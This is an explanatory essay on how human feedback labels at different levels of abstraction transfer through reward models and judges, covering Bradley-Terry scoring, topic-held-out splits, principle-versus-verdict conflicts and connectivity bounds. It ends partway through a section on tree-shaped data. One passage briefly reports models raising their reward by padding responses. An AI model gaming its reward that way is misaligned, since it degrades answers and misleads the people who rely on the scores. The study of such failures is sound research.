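# At what level of abstraction human feedback labels transfer across situations

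## What a human label covers and what it means for it to transfer

A human feedback label is one recorded judgment by a person about how an AI system behaves or should behave. It may be a choice between two answers, a score or a rule. Companies that build language models collect these labels to train and check the models, but people send an assistant far more kinds of message than anyone has time to judge. The companies therefore depend heavily on transfer, which means that labels from some situations improve accuracy in situations nobody labelled.

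The people who give labels are often experts with little time. In an hour, a doctor could compare about ten pairs of answers about chest pain. The same hour might be enough to list what any good answer about chest pain contains, or to write down how an assistant should handle emergencies in general. These labels differ in breadth, and there is no obvious reason they should transfer equally well to a question no doctor has looked at.

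### From a label to a score

Many labels take effect through a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single score for quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a score, then train it until the picked responses tend to score higher than the rejected ones. A second model, which users will talk to, then writes responses, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that the reward model scores highly more likely. This last stage uses only the scores, so if the reward model overrates careless answers on a topic that nobody labelled, training will produce more careless answers on that topic.

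The link between scores and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The formula turns the gap of 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82 that a person will choose A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is 0.20 and the scores hardly move. If the person chose B, the penalty is 1.70, and the push to close the gap is about four and a half times as strong. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability or the penalty, because both depend only on the difference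 between the scores.

Training on a label for one pair of responses also changes the scores of other responses to other prompts, because the same model weights produce every score. A label about chest pain therefore slightly shifts the score of an answer about headaches, and the shift may be in the right or the wrong direction.

Developers can also use a judge, a language model that evaluates responses, often without special training for the task. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt that lists qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth and requires a short explanation followed by a winner or a tie. To calibrate a judge, people compare its verdicts with human labels on the same cases, then rewrite its instructions or train it further where the two disagree. Developers can also give a judge a rule directly by writing it into the instructions, which they can't do with a standard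 reward model because its training data consist of pairs of responses with a winner marked.

The common measure for both kinds of evaluator is pairwise accuracy on pairs not used in training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines this as the average over all pairs, where a pair counts as 1 if the evaluator scores the chosen response higher, 0.5 if the scores tie, and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

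### One example at four levels

Health advice is a field in which both the breadth of the situation and the cost of a mistake are easy to see. One topic inside it is when to send someone to emergency care, and one subtopic of that is chest pain. A case is a single message with one or more responses. Say a man of 54 writes that his chest has felt tight for an hour, that he is sweating, and that he blames his lunch. The first response tells him to call an ambulance now. The second suggests an antacid, and a doctor's appointment if the pain is still there tomorrow. A doctor could record a label at any of these levels, in more than one form:

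| Level | As a verdict | As a criterion or principle |
|---|---|---|
| Field: health advice | "This assistant reassures people too readily." | "The advice matches the urgency of the worst plausible cause." |
| Topic: when to send someone to emergency care | "Of these two assistants, the first handles emergencies better." | "If the person needs emergency care, the first sentence says so." |
| Subtopic: chest pain | "Its answers on chest pain are mostly too relaxed." | "Anyone with chest tightness and sweating is told to call an ambulance." |
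| Case: this man's message | "The first response is better." | "The response tells him not to drive himself to hospital." |

Each row covers a smaller set of situations than the one above it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a piece of feedback as a value attached to a target. The target can be anything from one action in one state to the set of all possible behaviour, and its size is, in effect, the level of the label.

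The form of the judgment changes across the columns. A verdict records how good something is. A criterion is one checkable statement about what a good or bad response does, and a rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights. A principle is a statement of how a model should behave, meant to hold across topics.

A label's level and form can vary separately, as the table shows, though writers often conflate them because broad labels tend to be principles and narrow ones tend to be verdicts. "This assistant reassures people too readily" is a verdict, but it covers a whole field, and nobody could use it to mark a single response. The line about not driving to hospital is a criterion, but it fits only one message. Physicians wrote similar criteria for individual conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers. A study that compares verdicts on single cases with field-wide principles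 changes both level and form, so a difference in the results could come from either.

Existing taxonomies of human feedback only partly help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "abstraction" for whether a person judges a whole piece of behaviour or a feature of it, and "granularity" for how long a stretch of behaviour the person judges. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback* classifies feedback along nine dimensions, none of which is the range of subject matter a judgment covers.

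Much of the literature uses "granularity" in another sense, to mean how finely a label divides up a single case. In Wu, Hu and colleagues' *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), an old study on small models, workers marked which parts of an answer were irrelevant or false and whether the whole was incomplete. A reward model for completeness alone reached 70.9% pairwise accuracy, against 57.2% for a model of overall preference, and either kind of labelling took about six minutes per question. The two models predicted different things, so the gap mostly shows that it is easier to predict which answer leaves out less than which is better. A label can also be finer by having more levels on a rating scale. Developers usually reduce graded ratings to a winner and a loser, as Lambert notes, and Liu, Pan and colleagues' *Reward Modeling with Ordinal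 Feedback* (2024) tested how much information that loses. With five levels instead of two, a small Llama model went from 93.3% to 93.7% on familiar data and from 76.7% to 81.0% on an outside test set, though the labels came from a larger reward model rather than people. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues' *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) used ratings from 39 crowdworkers from Thailand on 1,020 questions about social attitudes. On a five-point scale, a learned way of combining ratings matched simple averaging with about 44% fewer raters, but on yes-or-no answers it needed almost as many raters as averaging did. Finer labels like these hold more information about each case, and Liu and colleagues' result suggests that this can help on unfamiliar material, but each label still covers only one case.

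### Three distances of transfer

Suppose doctors have labelled a few hundred cases about chest pain and allergic reactions, all under the topic of emergency care. The closest case to which their labels might transfer is a new one in a labelled subtopic, such as another person with chest pain. A case in a new subtopic, such as sudden severe headache, is further away because the signs of danger are different, but the decision is still whether to go to hospital. A case in a new topic, such as whether two medicines are safe together, is the furthest. It mostly doesn't involve deciding whether to go to hospital, and shares only something vaguer with the labelled cases, perhaps the need to take worst cases seriously.

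*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, divides shifts in a roughly similar way, into new responses, new questions within a domain and new domains, and reports that reward models lose accuracy under all three. Accuracy can therefore fall even over the short distance, because a case includes its responses. If a newer assistant answers the 54-year-old's message in a different style, the reward model faces a new case, even though a doctor has labelled that message.

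Transfer at any of these distances is the difference between a judge's accuracy with the labels and its accuracy without them, on the same held-out pairs, and it can be negative. Accuracy alone doesn't measure transfer because language models learn a good deal about medicine before anyone labels anything. If a judge picks the right answer in 78% of headache pairs before it sees the chest-pain labels and in 80% afterwards, those labels contributed two percentage points.

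A model is usually tested on a random share of the labelled cases, held back from training. This measures only the shortest distance of transfer, to new cases in subtopics that already have labels. Suppose 1,000 cases are spread evenly over 20 subtopics and a random fifth are held back. On average, each subtopic keeps 40 of its 50 cases in the training set, so nearly every test case has dozens of labelled neighbours. The chance that any subtopic lands wholly in the test set is less than one in a billion billion billion. A model can therefore score high on this test and still fail completely on a subtopic with no labelled cases, such as headaches.

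The remedy is to hold out whole subtopics or topics, and researchers on text classification have worked out how to do this fairly. *Yesterday's News* (2024), on detecting misinformation, splits one collection of news articles twice, once at random and once by reserving the smallest topic clusters, about a fifth of the articles, for testing. But small clusters may differ from large ones in more than topic, which could bias the comparison. *Dive into the Chasm* (2024) avoids this by putting every topic in the test set exactly once over three rounds. It also gives the random split the same number of training and test items as the topic split, so a gap between their results cannot come from one model having had more data.

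Even a careful split probably overestimates the model's performance somewhat. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compared several kinds of split with freshly collected data in language-processing tasks. Random splits consistently overestimated performance, and deliberately difficult splits came closer but often overestimated it too. All the topics in a dataset share a collection method, a period, and often the same annotators, while the next user's message shares none of these.

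### Reach and interpretation

A label about a whole field applies to more cases than a verdict on one message, but it determines less of the right response in each case. For example, suppose two more people write about chest pain. One is 19 and has a sore spot on a rib after a day of moving furniture. The other has panic attacks, with tightness and sweating, and has been to the emergency department three times this month with normal results each time.

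Applying the field-wide principle in the table requires judging what is "plausible". Two careful doctors could disagree about that for the person with panic attacks, and so could two judges built on different language models. The subtopic criterion leaves far less room for disagreement. Following it means sending that person to hospital for a fourth time, which may or may not be right. It doesn't apply to the sore rib, let alone to a sudden headache.

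In giving a verdict on the 54-year-old's message, the doctor has already done the interpreting, but only for that message. The better response told him to call an ambulance, but it may also have been shorter, been firmer in tone, or left out antacids. Any of these differences would explain the one comparison, so a reward model could learn to favor any of them. Length is a known problem, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites work in which models raised their reward by padding their responses. A principle has to be interpreted each time someone applies it, whereas a verdict is interpreted during training, when the reward model in effect fixes which other cases count as similar.

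Breadth can also make labelling harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that models may learn more easily from judgments about features, while people may in some contexts find abstract judgments harder than intuitive ones about a particular instance. Wu and colleagues found that their workers agreed more on specific kinds of error than on overall preference, and attributed this to the more concrete definitions. But a concrete criterion can still be broad. For example, "If the person needs emergency care, the first sentence says so" covers an entire topic, and almost anyone could check it once it is settled that the person needs emergency care.

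## How the level of a question changes people's answers

A doctor may believe that emergency advice should always err on the side of caution, and still be reluctant to send a person with panic attacks to hospital for a fourth time. Which view ends up in the training data depends on whether she was asked about emergencies in general or about that person's message. A label's level of abstraction therefore affects what it measures as well as how many situations it covers.

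### A principle and its instance

In the best-known demonstration, from the philosophy paper *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) asked students at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. If a man there orders French fries at lunch, then given the past, he had to order them. In Universe B, earlier events cause almost everything, but not human decisions. Over 90% of the students thought our own universe was more like B.

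Nichols and Knobe then randomly assigned the students different questions. Some answered a general question about whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% of them said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and wants to be with his secretary, so he sets up a device that burns down his house with his wife and three children inside. In this group, 72% said that Bill was fully morally responsible. The two majority answers contradict each other, because if Bill is fully responsible, then a person in Universe A can be. No student answered both questions, but random assignment makes the groups comparable. If 72% of students would hold Bill fully responsible and 86% would deny that anyone in his universe could be, at least 58% would do both.

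Part of the gap may have come from the wording. Bill's story was long enough for readers to lose track of which universe he lived in, and the question about him was whether he was fully responsible, while the general question was only whether full responsibility was possible. In a one-sentence version, Bill stabs his family and the question is whether he could possibly be fully responsible. 50% said yes, compared with 14% for the general question, which narrowed the gap from 58 percentage points to 36.

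Nichols and Knobe thought that emotion was the most likely cause. On their preferred account, most people hold a theory that nobody in Universe A is responsible, but horror at a murder stops them from applying it. A rival account is that people normally assign responsibility through emotional reactions, and the general question brings out a theory they seldom use, much as asking native speakers for the rules of syntax tells you little about how they talk. People may also have a way of judging particular cases that needs no emotion but can't handle general questions. To separate emotion from concreteness, Nichols and Knobe compared two men in Universe A, both described concretely. Only 23% of students said that a tax cheat could be fully responsible, while 64% said that a rapist could be.

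Later research supports the gap between answers to general and concrete questions better than it supports emotion as the explanation. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, a survey of the experiments, reports that the gap is robust and has appeared in cross-cultural studies. But in *Moral responsibility and free will*, Feltz and Cova (2014) pooled studies of emotion and found that it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in answers. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a continuing debate over what explains the gap.

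An experiment by George Loewenstein and a colleague, which Nichols and Knobe describe, comes closer to changing only the level. Players in a game could cooperate or cheat in private, and cooperators could then penalize a cheat whom they knew only by a number. Some set the penalty before drawing the number from an envelope, and others set it afterwards. Those who had already drawn the number chose harsher penalties, even though they learned nothing about the person from it. They also reported more anger, which statistically accounted for the difference. Emotion may therefore matter more in some tasks than in others.

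A developer who collected only principles from these students would have recorded that nobody in Universe A is responsible, while one who collected only verdicts on murderers would mostly have recorded that the murderers are responsible. None of these people were experts judging an AI system, however, and there is no reason to expect a gap of the same size in medical advice.

### Spotting a feature and finding a violation

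People's answers can also conflict when every question is about a single case. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each prohibited three features. For example, a dog broke the pet code if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking.

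Crowdworkers then labelled photographs or comments under one of two sets of instructions. Workers giving factual labels said whether each feature was present, without being told about any rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker ticked at least one feature. Workers giving normative labels read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. For each rule, 20 workers labelled each of 2,000 items under each set of instructions.

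The factual labels produced more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. The two methods' labels differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. They differed significantly for 63% of the meals where at least a fifth of the factual labels disagreed with the majority.

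Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Telling the factual labellers about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close the gap. It also made no difference whether workers gave their verdict before or after listing the features, or whether the question was about complying with the rule or violating it. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging someone, since wrongly finding a violation could force a dog's owner out of their home, while wrongly calling the dog large is just a bad description. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

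The difference carried over to small image and text classifiers, which the researchers trained on each kind of label and tested against normative labels on held-out items. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. Using factual labels hurt about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or throwing away 50 to 95% of the data. On the forum comments, moving to a larger model raised accuracy by 2.1%, while training the smaller one on normative labels instead raised it by 5.5%. That comparison is rough, because results on the comments varied a good deal between training runs.

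The test favored normative labels by design, and it is the right test only if the developer wants to reproduce people's verdicts. The researchers also chose items in which at least one prohibited feature was arguably present, so their sets probably contained more borderline cases than a random sample would. The finding still matters for anyone who builds a score from criteria. If doctors mark the faults in an answer and a formula turns those marks into a verdict, that verdict may be stricter than the one the same doctors would have given directly.

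### One written rule or each person's own view

The doctors' answers will also depend on whose standard they think they are applying. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, where everyone applies one written rule, from descriptive annotation, where each person gives their own view. A hospital that wants an assistant to follow its triage policy needs prescriptive labels, while a developer who wants to know which answers patients find condescending needs descriptive ones, preferably from many patients.

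Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, got the same question about criteria but only a short definition of hate speech.

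The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the fact that people would often agree by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often pairs of annotators agreed, and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Annotators who gave their own views agreed 73.9% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. With detailed guidelines, agreement rose to 93.7% and kappa to 0.78, while with the short definition kappa was 0.15.

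So a broad statement of the rule did not increase agreement. The posts that the control group disagreed about also didn't differ systematically from those that divided the group giving personal views, which suggests that people with a one-line definition fell back on their own opinions. The longer guidelines added every kind of detail at once, so the experiment can't show which kind raised agreement. High agreement also doesn't show that a rule is good, since people who consistently apply a bad rule will have a high kappa too.

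Disagreement between the doctors means different things under the two approaches. If they are applying a written policy, someone has misapplied it or it is unclear. If they are giving their own views, they may really disagree or someone may have been careless, and we can't tell which from the labels alone. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset creators never choose between the approaches, so their labels neither capture the range of opinion properly nor follow one standard. A reward model trained on such labels would apply a mix of unstated standards to cases that nobody labelled.

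Balagopalan and colleagues argue that even the prescriptive approach that Röttger and colleagues describe collects factual labels. Asking whether a post meets the definition of hate speech differs from asking whether it breaks a forum's rules.

### How much general principles leave open

Detailed guidelines take a long time to write, so developers often rely on short general principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much discretion such principles leave to the person or model applying them. In one example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. One response sends the user straight to a doctor, another mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumors, and a third promises that the user is perfectly healthy and just needs sleep. The best response depends on whether the labeller prioritizes referral to experts, accuracy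 or reducing anxiety, all of which are reasonable principles for health advice.

Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, which developed a way to draw principles from users, to two public datasets of human preferences about safety, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of responses, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which one better followed each principle, allowing it to answer neither. They called it consensus if at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other, conflict if principles pointed in opposite directions, and indifference if none favored either response. The principles settle the answer only under consensus. Conflict occurred in 15 to 20% of pairs.

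Buyl and colleagues used two measures to study labellers. "Arbitrariness" is the share of consensus pairs in which a labeller preferred the response that the principles opposed. "Discrepancy" is the share of pairs of principles that two labellers rank in opposite orders. To get each labeller's ranking, they looked at which principle the labeller sided with when two conflicted. They then calculated a weight for every principle from these choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of responses, and sorted the principles by weight.

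| Labeller | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, PKU data | Discrepancy from humans, Anthropic data | Discrepancy from humans, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B chat model trained with the reward model | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |

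In Anthropic's data, the annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and little to being helpful or protecting free speech. No principle won every conflict. The reward model learned this ranking fairly well. Its discrepancy of 14.3% means that it put about 30 of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 principles in the opposite order. Claude and DeepSeek differed more from the annotators on the same data, and a judge that gets a list of principles without a ranking would also have to get its priorities from something other than the list. The figures for the small chat model are weak evidence about principles, because the model probably couldn't do the comparison task properly. It went against the consensus more often than random guessing would have, and did about as badly before training.

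"Arbitrariness" is too harsh a word for the human figures. The 28.9% is more safely read as the share of human choices that differed from GPT-4o's interpretation of 21 principles the annotators never saw. A choice that went against the consensus may have rested on a consideration missing from the list, or GPT-4o may have misread a principle. GPT-4o's own arbitrariness was below 1%, but only because the consensus came from its own judgments.

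Buyl and colleagues point out that more specific principles conflict less often but leave more pairs in which none of them applies.

### When a principle and a verdict conflict

If the doctor's principle implies a different answer from the one she gives on the case, a developer who has collected both the principle and the verdict must decide which to correct.

One view is that when a principle conflicts with people's verdicts on particular cases, the principle should be revised. A real case contains details that nobody considered when writing the principle, and people can often recognize a good answer without being able to say what makes it good. Supporters of this view compare it to syntax, where linguists test a proposed rule against sentences that speakers accept and drop the rule if it fails. Balagopalan and colleagues take a similar position on systems meant to reproduce human judgment,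 noting that courts don't usually ask a jury to report its findings of fact before it decides on guilt.

The opposite view is that principles should correct verdicts, because verdicts respond to things that shouldn't matter. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, participants decided whether to grant two applications, one involving MS and the other depression. They generally granted the MS application when they saw it first, but tended to refuse the same application after deciding the depression one. Nichols and Knobe describe an experiment in which people who had just watched a video of a bully judged unrelated acts of negligence more severely. A written principle doesn't change with the previous case or the labeller's mood. Other people can also read it and object to it, which is harder with ten thousand unexplained preferences.

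But knowing where an answer came from doesn't settle whether it is right. Nichols and Knobe write that people's answers about Bill could be correct even if anger distorts them, and that people could apply their own standards of responsibility perfectly when the standards themselves are wrong.

Reflective equilibrium is a philosophical procedure for reconciling general principles with verdicts about particular cases, without giving either a permanent advantage. Nelson Goodman described it in 1955 for the rules of logic, and John Rawls named it and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with verdicts they hold with some confidence, leaving out those made in haste or anger, or with something to gain. They look for principles that would explain these verdicts, and then for cases where the principles and verdicts conflict. In each conflict, they revise whichever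 seems less credible on reflection and check how the change affects their other principles and verdicts. They stop, at least for the time being, when the principles and verdicts fit together.

A doctor might consider the rule that anyone with chest tightness and sweating should call an ambulance. Her first reaction is that a patient with panic attacks shouldn't go back to hospital. She asks herself why, and decides it is because the patient has had three normal results this month. She then imagines the same patient with a new pain spreading down one arm, and finds that she would want an ambulance after all. She might add an exception to the rule for attacks that closely match the ones already investigated. Or she might keep the rule and change her verdict, because last week's normal result is weak evidence about today and a wasted trip is far less bad than a missed heart attack.

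The procedure doesn't guarantee a good result. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making a person's judgments consistent achieves little if the judgments weren't credible to begin with. Two careful doctors could settle on different rules. People may also reach consistency by reinterpreting the facts. Balagopalan and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were leaning towards a verdict began to see ambiguous facts as supporting it. A doctor revising her rules could likewise decide that the panicking patient's symptoms were milder than they first appeared.

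Annotation teams already do something similar when they use written guidelines. Röttger and colleagues advise treating a disagreement as a sign either that someone misapplied the guidelines, in which case an expert can correct the label, or that the guidelines need rewriting, which may take several rounds. This works only when annotators disagree. Annotators will all apply a clear but bad rule the same way, so the team will have no reason to revisit it unless it also asks some of the experts for their own verdicts before showing them the rule.

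## How a reward model carries one label to other cases

Even a team that collects its labels carefully relies on the reward model to apply them to new cases. How a label changes a new case's score depends on what that case shares with the labelled pair.

### From one pair to every other score

A language model converts a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers called a hidden representation. The numbers reflect features of the text such as its subject, tone and length, though few correspond neatly to one feature. A reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights form a scoring direction, and responses whose representations lie further along it score higher.

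*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* derives what one training step does to the score of an unlabelled response. For simplicity, the derivation assumes that training changes only the weights and leaves the representations fixed. If a person preferred response A to response B, the score of any other response changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} = \eta \, p_{\text{wrong}} \; h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_A - h_B)$$

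Here each $h$ is a hidden representation, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. Subtracting $h_B$ from $h_A$ cancels everything the two responses share, including anything that depends only on the prompt. Training then adds a small multiple of the remaining difference to the scoring direction. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, so the new response's score rises if it shares the features that distinguish A from B and falls if it has the opposite ones.

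Training usually changes the representations too, which adds terms that are harder to interpret. The paper's experiments trained the whole model, and the results still matched the simpler formula's predictions.

### Competing explanations of one label

Suppose in the 54-year-old man's case, the ambulance response mentions a hospital and is 200 words long, while the antacid response doesn't mention one and is 100 words long. The doctor's preference for the ambulance response then fits the rule she had in mind, "refer urgent symptoms", but it also fits "mention hospitals" and "write longer answers".

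A hypothetical reward model has only three features: whether the response sends someone with urgent symptoms to emergency care (1 or 0), whether it mentions a hospital (1 or 0), and its length in hundreds of words. The preferred response scores 1 higher than the other on each feature. If all the weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.2, one training step raises every weight to 0.1, so the model learns to favor all three features to the same degree.

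The table shows what this does to four pairs that the doctor hasn't labelled. A positive gap means that the better response scores higher.

| New pair | Better response | Worse response | Gap after the chest-pain label | Gap after two more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw pain and breathlessness | Ambulance, mentions hospital, 150 words | Dentist, 150 words | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Sudden severe headache | Ambulance, no mention of hospital, 50 words | Advice on migraine, 300 words | −0.15 | +0.63 |
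| Sore rib after moving furniture | Rest, 100 words | Go to hospital, 100 words | −0.10 | +0.005 |
| Two medicines that interact badly | Clear warning, 50 words | Vague reassurance, 150 words | −0.10 | +0.17 |

After one label, the model gets only the most similar case right. It does worst on the headache case because the responses differ so much in length, and a large difference in one feature can outweigh a feature that matters more. In the medicines pair, neither response mentions a hospital or deals with urgent symptoms, so all that transfers from the label to this new topic is a preference for length, which the doctor didn't intend.

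A hundred more chest-pain pairs in which a longer response sends someone to hospital would raise all three weights together without fixing these mistakes. Labelling the sore-rib pair and then the headache pair works much better. The rib label cancels the weight on hospitals, and the headache label makes the weight on length negative while doubling the weight on urgent referral. The model then ranks all four pairs correctly, including the unlabelled medicines pair. The gap in the original chest-pain pair shrinks from 0.30 to 0.03, so this model would need more labels to be reliable.

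Real representations have thousands of features, and one might be close to "takes the worst case seriously", which would help with medicines for the right reason. But if the representations are fixed, a label can only strengthen features the language model already has. Even "refers urgent symptoms" combines urgent symptoms in the message with a referral in the response. A reward model whose representations lacked that combination could learn to favor referral in general, but it would then also favor sending the person with the sore rib to hospital.

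A label may also attach to wording instead of meaning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tested this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement, where agreeing responses were preferred and disagreeing ones rejected. Standard reward models ranked paraphrases of these responses correctly every time. Implicit reward models, which score a response by the probability a language model assigns to its exact words, were right only about 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one phrasing had lowered that of others with the same meaning. However, the test was very easy, and standard reward models did lose accuracy when the researchers paraphrased or translated ordinary chat responses.

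### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyze the same problem in general terms. They begin with the comparisons and don't assume that people have a hidden quality score for each response. Suppose that for a given prompt $x$, the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two pools. The Bradley–Terry formula then fits the data exactly, and with enough labels the score of a response $y$ approaches

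$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are how often the response appears in the preferred and rejected pools. A response that is three times as common among the preferred ones gets a score of about 1.1, whatever the reason people preferred it. If the formula doesn't fit the data, training finds the closest approximation, giving most weight to the pairs that people compared most often. One warning sign of a poor fit is that someone made the preferred responses by editing the rejected ones.

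With limited labels, accuracy also depends on the margin of each pair and the model's error in estimating it. The margin is the difference between the pair's two scores under the target, the scoring function that the developer hopes to recover. If the model's estimate of the margin is off by 1, it still ranks the pair correctly when the true margin is 1.5, but could reverse the order when the true margin is 0.3.

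Connectivity measures whether the training comparisons can tell apart scoring functions that would disagree in use. Pukdee and colleagues define it as

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\text{Var}_{\text{test}}(f - g)}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two different scoring functions the model could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the margin that $f$ gives to a pair. The numerator is how much the two functions disagree about the training pairs. The denominator is how much their difference varies across the responses to a test prompt, which determines how differently they would rank those responses. Connectivity is the lowest possible value of this ratio, so it is low if any two functions nearly agree on the training pairs but their difference varies widely across the test responses.

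With only the chest-pain label, the three-feature model has zero connectivity, because "refer urgent symptoms" and "write longer answers" give the same margin for the labelled pair but different margins for the headache pair. Once the rib and headache pairs are also labelled, no two sets of weights give the same margins for all three pairs, so connectivity rises above zero.

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a lower limit on accuracy, which holds with high probability:

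$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\text{margin}| \ge k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2 \lambda}$$

The first term is the share of test pairs with a true margin of at least $k$, and the second is a penalty for estimation error. $C$ falls as the number of labels grows and rises with the flexibility of the model. The limit holds for any positive $k$, so we can choose the $k$ that makes it highest. This version assumes that the model can learn the target function. Because connectivity describes the worst case, a model may do much better than the limit. In simulations with 16 items, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low and sometimes poor even when it was high. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

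The next experiment trained four reward models on real data, using 10,000 preference pairs from each of four public datasets. Each model learned only a set of scoring weights, while the representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed fixed. Two of the datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, emphasize safety. SHP ranks Reddit replies by their votes, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. All four models were tested on the same held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which a stronger reward model had relabelled.

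| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two safety datasets produced larger margins than SHP but accuracy about four points lower. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to low connectivity. A model can separate safe answers from dangerous ones by a wide margin without learning much about which of two harmless answers follows an instruction better. SHP had the highest connectivity but came second in accuracy to UltraFeedback, which had larger margins, so connectivity alone wasn't enough either.

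This is suggestive, but there are only four datasets, and they differ in their labellers, their style and much else. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because its test came from its own collection. Neither connectivity nor margins explain why PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF, since it had about a quarter of the connectivity and slightly smaller margins. The margins in the table are the ones the models learned, because nobody knows the true ones. Developers can calculate connectivity before they collect more labels, but Pukdee and colleagues say that practical ways to increase it remain an open question.

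The danger is that the doctors give many clear-cut verdicts on one subtopic. Such labels are easy to give and fit, and the model would rank similar pairs confidently, but the labels might never distinguish between rules that agree on that subtopic and give different verdicts elsewhere.

### Chain-shaped and tree-shaped data

The connections between comparisons also matter in *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which models transfer as inference across an "induced Bayesian network". Each node is a possible response to one prompt, and an edge joins two responses if the score of one is evidence about the score of the other. Some edges come from human comparisons. Others come from the pretrained language model, which treats certain responses as similar before anyone labels them.

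Suppose nobody has compared "call an ambulance" with "drink some milk" as a reply to the 54-year-old. Someone has compared "call an ambulance" with "take an antacid", and the language model treats antacids and milk as similar advice. The network therefore has a path between the two responses through "take an antacid", and each step adds uncertainty. If the comparison adds a variance of 3 and the similarity adds 1, the estimated difference in score has a variance of 4. Qiu and colleagues call the variance along the best path the inference distance. They average it over all pairs of responses to measure how well a dataset supports generalization.

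They compare two ways of producing the responses. In chain-shaped data, the language model writes every response separately. In tree-shaped data, it writes an opening, continues it in several ways, and branches again, so that many responses share their first few sentences. For example, the opening "Chest tightness with sweating can mean a heart problem" might have one branch that recommends an ambulance and another that recommends an appointment next week. The tree shows which responses share text, not how their topics are related.

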